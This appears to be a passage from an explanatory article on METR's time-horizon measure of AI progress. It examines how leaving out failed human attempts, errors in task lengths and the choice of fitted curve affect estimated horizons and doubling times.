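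The days are also not a direct measure of speed, since participants worked on several tasks at once and the researchers released some tasks later than others. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, and more people qualified with the models than without. Comparing only the people who started virus production would therefore again have selected people by their success. The researchers compared everyone they had randomly assigned, but they caution that the results for separate tasks still mix the effect of AI help with the effects of timing and prerequisites.

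## METR's time horizon: leaving out failed human attempts

One of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress is also based on human working times. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a model by its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the model takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning, that take people between one second and 30 hours.

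Each model attempts each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

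This fit counts a model's failed runs as failures, but for most tasks it leaves out failed human attempts, because t is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.

### Which attempts count

METR paid professionals to attempt the tasks and timed them. On the two longer task sets, HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, or 51%. On the third set, whose tasks take seconds, 236 of 249 succeeded, so leaving out failures hardly matters there.

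The success rate on the tasks that the filter affects may be higher than 51%, because an appendix lists 286 successes in about 460 attempts on HCAST alone (62%). The seven RE-Bench tasks don't need the filter because METR sets their length at eight hours and measures quality instead, so no completion times are missing. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours.

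Kwa and colleagues left out failures partly because using them properly would have required many more attempts per task, and attempts are expensive. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme made this worse, because a contractor with an unpromising task could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to another.

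They acknowledge that the filter makes task lengths too short and so understates what models can do. ARC-AGI-3's baseline has a similar bias because it counts only players who finished a level. They expect the largest errors on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded, and say METR may therefore be underestimating the pace of progress.

### What a failed attempt adds

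Suppose four people attempt a task. Two succeed, after 2 and 4 hours, and the other two are still working when they reach an eight-hour limit. The geometric mean of the successful times is √(2 × 4) = 2.8 hours. The Kaplan-Meier curve for all four attempts falls to 0.75 at 2 hours and 0.5 at 4 hours, so it gives a median of 4 hours, which is 41% longer.

Another reasonable method gives an even longer time. Human times on these tasks roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. METR estimated the curve's standard deviation at 0.78 in natural logarithms in a March 2026 note. A bell curve of that width fits the four attempts best when its centre is at 6.2 hours.

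Both calculations treat the failures as right-censored, which is safe when a fixed limit ended the attempts but less safe when people quit. If the two people who failed had instead given up after one hour, before anyone finished, the Kaplan-Meier estimate would depend only on the two successes, and the geometric mean would still be 2.8 hours.

The censored estimate is right only if people quit for reasons unrelated to their progress. If they quit because they were stuck, it is as biased as the filtered one, and if they would never have finished, the curve should again reach one half only at 4 hours. METR's pay scheme gave people a reason to quit tasks that were going badly, so treating every failure as censored would probably still underestimate task lengths.

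If a task's length means the time a qualified person needs, METR is right to leave out people who lack the relevant expertise, such as someone who has never used the software involved. But leaving out failed attempts also removes qualified people who were slow or unlucky. Kwa and colleagues give the example of tasks that require guessing, where people and models alike can fail by guessing wrong.

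### Putting the failures back

In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of the time horizon, one of the paper's main authors accepts that survival analysis would increase the estimated task lengths, but stands by the decision to leave failures out. The author also warns that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would alone raise the averages by about 25%.

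The March note listed accounting for failed human attempts among the reasonable changes that METR had not yet made. ErnestScribbler (2026) made that change in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of 29 November, and found that it raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase of this size would raise METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to between 6 and 7 hours, well within METR's 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

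Random error in the task lengths has the opposite effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include many whose times are too long, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower their horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A 30% reduction would, by coincidence, nearly cancel the increase for failed attempts, leaving a horizon within about 10% of its original value.

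Who does the tasks can matter far more than either correction. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix a few issues in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the recorded lengths are probably longer than an expert would need in their daily work, because the testers knew less about the context. The lengths can therefore be too short for METR's testers and still too long for someone who knows the code.

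### Tasks that nobody finished

When nobody completes a task, METR estimates how long it would take a human. In the enlarged task suite of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Leaving out failed attempts therefore has little direct effect on most of these long tasks, where it would distort the times most, but the estimates may have their own errors.

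*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises both concerns, pointing out that testers could drop tasks they were making no progress on and that most attempts effectively ended at eight hours. Suppose one task takes 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. Their measured lengths would be about the same, because all the successes would fall between 1 and 8 hours. But 78% of attempts would succeed on the first task and only 7% on the second, and leaving out failed attempts discards that information.

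The contributor trusts the estimates even less. No tester completed the contributor's own task under METR's conditions, so its estimated length depended mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the number was higher. METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

If measured lengths are too short and estimated lengths too long, progress from measured tasks to estimated ones will look faster than it is. But when the contributor removed all the estimated tasks, the trend hardly changed, possibly because the models of the time failed most of those tasks, so the tasks' exact lengths had little effect on the fit. This explanation is weaker for newer models, which complete many more of the long tasks.

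### Level and growth

These errors affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If every task took 1.4 times as long as METR recorded, every horizon would be 1.4 times as long, and horizons would still double at the same rate. The growth rate changes only if this factor depends on the length of the task. For example, if a task with recorded time t has a true time proportional to t^γ, each horizon h becomes proportional to h^γ, and the doubling time is divided by γ.

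Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. Suppose leaving out failed human attempts has no effect on one-second tasks but makes 12-hour tasks look like 8-hour ones, with the error growing steadily in between. Then γ is 1.04 and the true doubling time is 199 days. Now suppose the error starts at 10 minutes instead, and the trend covers only models with horizons between 10 minutes and 8 hours. Then γ is 1.10, and a measured doubling time of 207 days would mean a true one of 187.

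METR's January note makes the same argument from the range of task lengths, which spans a factor of about 10,000. It also includes a warning from METR researcher Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the longest tasks could still distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The re-analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the hard tasks look too short relative to the easy ones, and true growth is faster than measured.

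Errors in the growth rate affect forecasts much more than errors in the horizons themselves. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving every horizon would delay the arrival of month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. By the same reasoning, if all horizons were 28% to 47% higher, each milestone would come about two and a half to four months earlier at the 2019–2025 growth rate.

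Other statisticians have questioned METR's formula rather than the human times, because it assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For some older models, the paper's estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals.

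Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth or address the filter. They take METR's human times as given, including the 29% that come from experts' judgement instead of successful attempts. Those times may help to explain the flat region. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of attempts at tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time is weak evidence of how hard the task itself is.

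Better estimates of past time horizons may not be enough to predict future ones. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's newer data and finds that they match it equally well but give very different forecasts.

### A time horizon for people

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the human testers by the method they use for models, counting failed attempts as failures. The result was about 1.5 hours, although one might expect about eight, since METR paid the testers for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider the result artificially low because so many failures seemed to come from the pay scheme.

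Leaving out failed attempts lowers the figure further. The four-person task in the earlier example is recorded as 2.8 hours long, and half of the people failed it. If every task near that length were similar, people would have a horizon of 2.8 hours even though everyone had eight hours available. Recording the task as 4 hours long would raise the human horizon to 4 hours without changing anyone's performance.

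*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an early 2026 post, argues that models should be measured against people's actual success rate at each task length, not a fixed 50%. Its *human-relative horizon* is the task length at which the model's fitted success curve crosses the human curve. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than METR's human testers on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, the length at which both succeeded a little over a third of the time. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

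The new measure still uses METR's task lengths, as the post acknowledges. An error in those lengths shifts the human and AI curves in the same way, so it changes the length at which they cross but not which is ahead on a given task. However, the measure counts every human failure against people, including failures caused by boredom or the pay scheme, which METR had good reason to exclude.

This measure is also very sensitive to the slopes (β) of the curves. Suppose people have a horizon of 1.5 hours and a β of 0.54, and a model has a horizon of 5 hours. If the model's β is 0.88, the curves cross at 34 hours. If its β is 0.64, they cross at about 3,300 hours, although the model now completes only 74% of one-hour tasks instead of 80%. Modest changes in slope can therefore produce a very short doubling time in this measure, at task lengths far beyond those METR has tested.

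### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied survival analysis to the models' success rates. Here the event is failure instead of completion, and time is the human length of the task. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work that a person would need, so that

p = 2^(−t / h).

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task may consist of many steps, and an agent that fails any of them fails the task.

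Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. Ord considered the 0.25 ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise, and presented the model as a rough approximation that still needed a formal test.

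In its March note, METR tried a more flexible version of Ord's curve, the *Weibull curve*, p = exp(−(t / λ)^κ), where λ sets the timescale. The two curves are the same when κ is 1, and a κ below 1 means that the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. The Weibull curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's logistic curve. After METR adjusted for errors in the task lengths, the Weibull curve gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18, which implies a κ of about 0.66, so the failure rate does not look constant.

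Ord pointed out that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates would also produce a falling rate overall, because the longer successes come mostly from the easier tasks. A falling rate therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all have the same result on only 3% of tasks.

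Human success rates also fall more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the tasks that take around 12 hours. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, the success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, the correct figure for 6 hours.) People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but Ord notes that combining people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

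### Tasks of a week

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were barely adequate for measuring the strongest models. In March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite includes tasks with much longer estimated human times. If METR still has few successful human attempts at such tasks, leaving out failed attempts will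 matter less for them, and the accuracy of the estimates will matter more.
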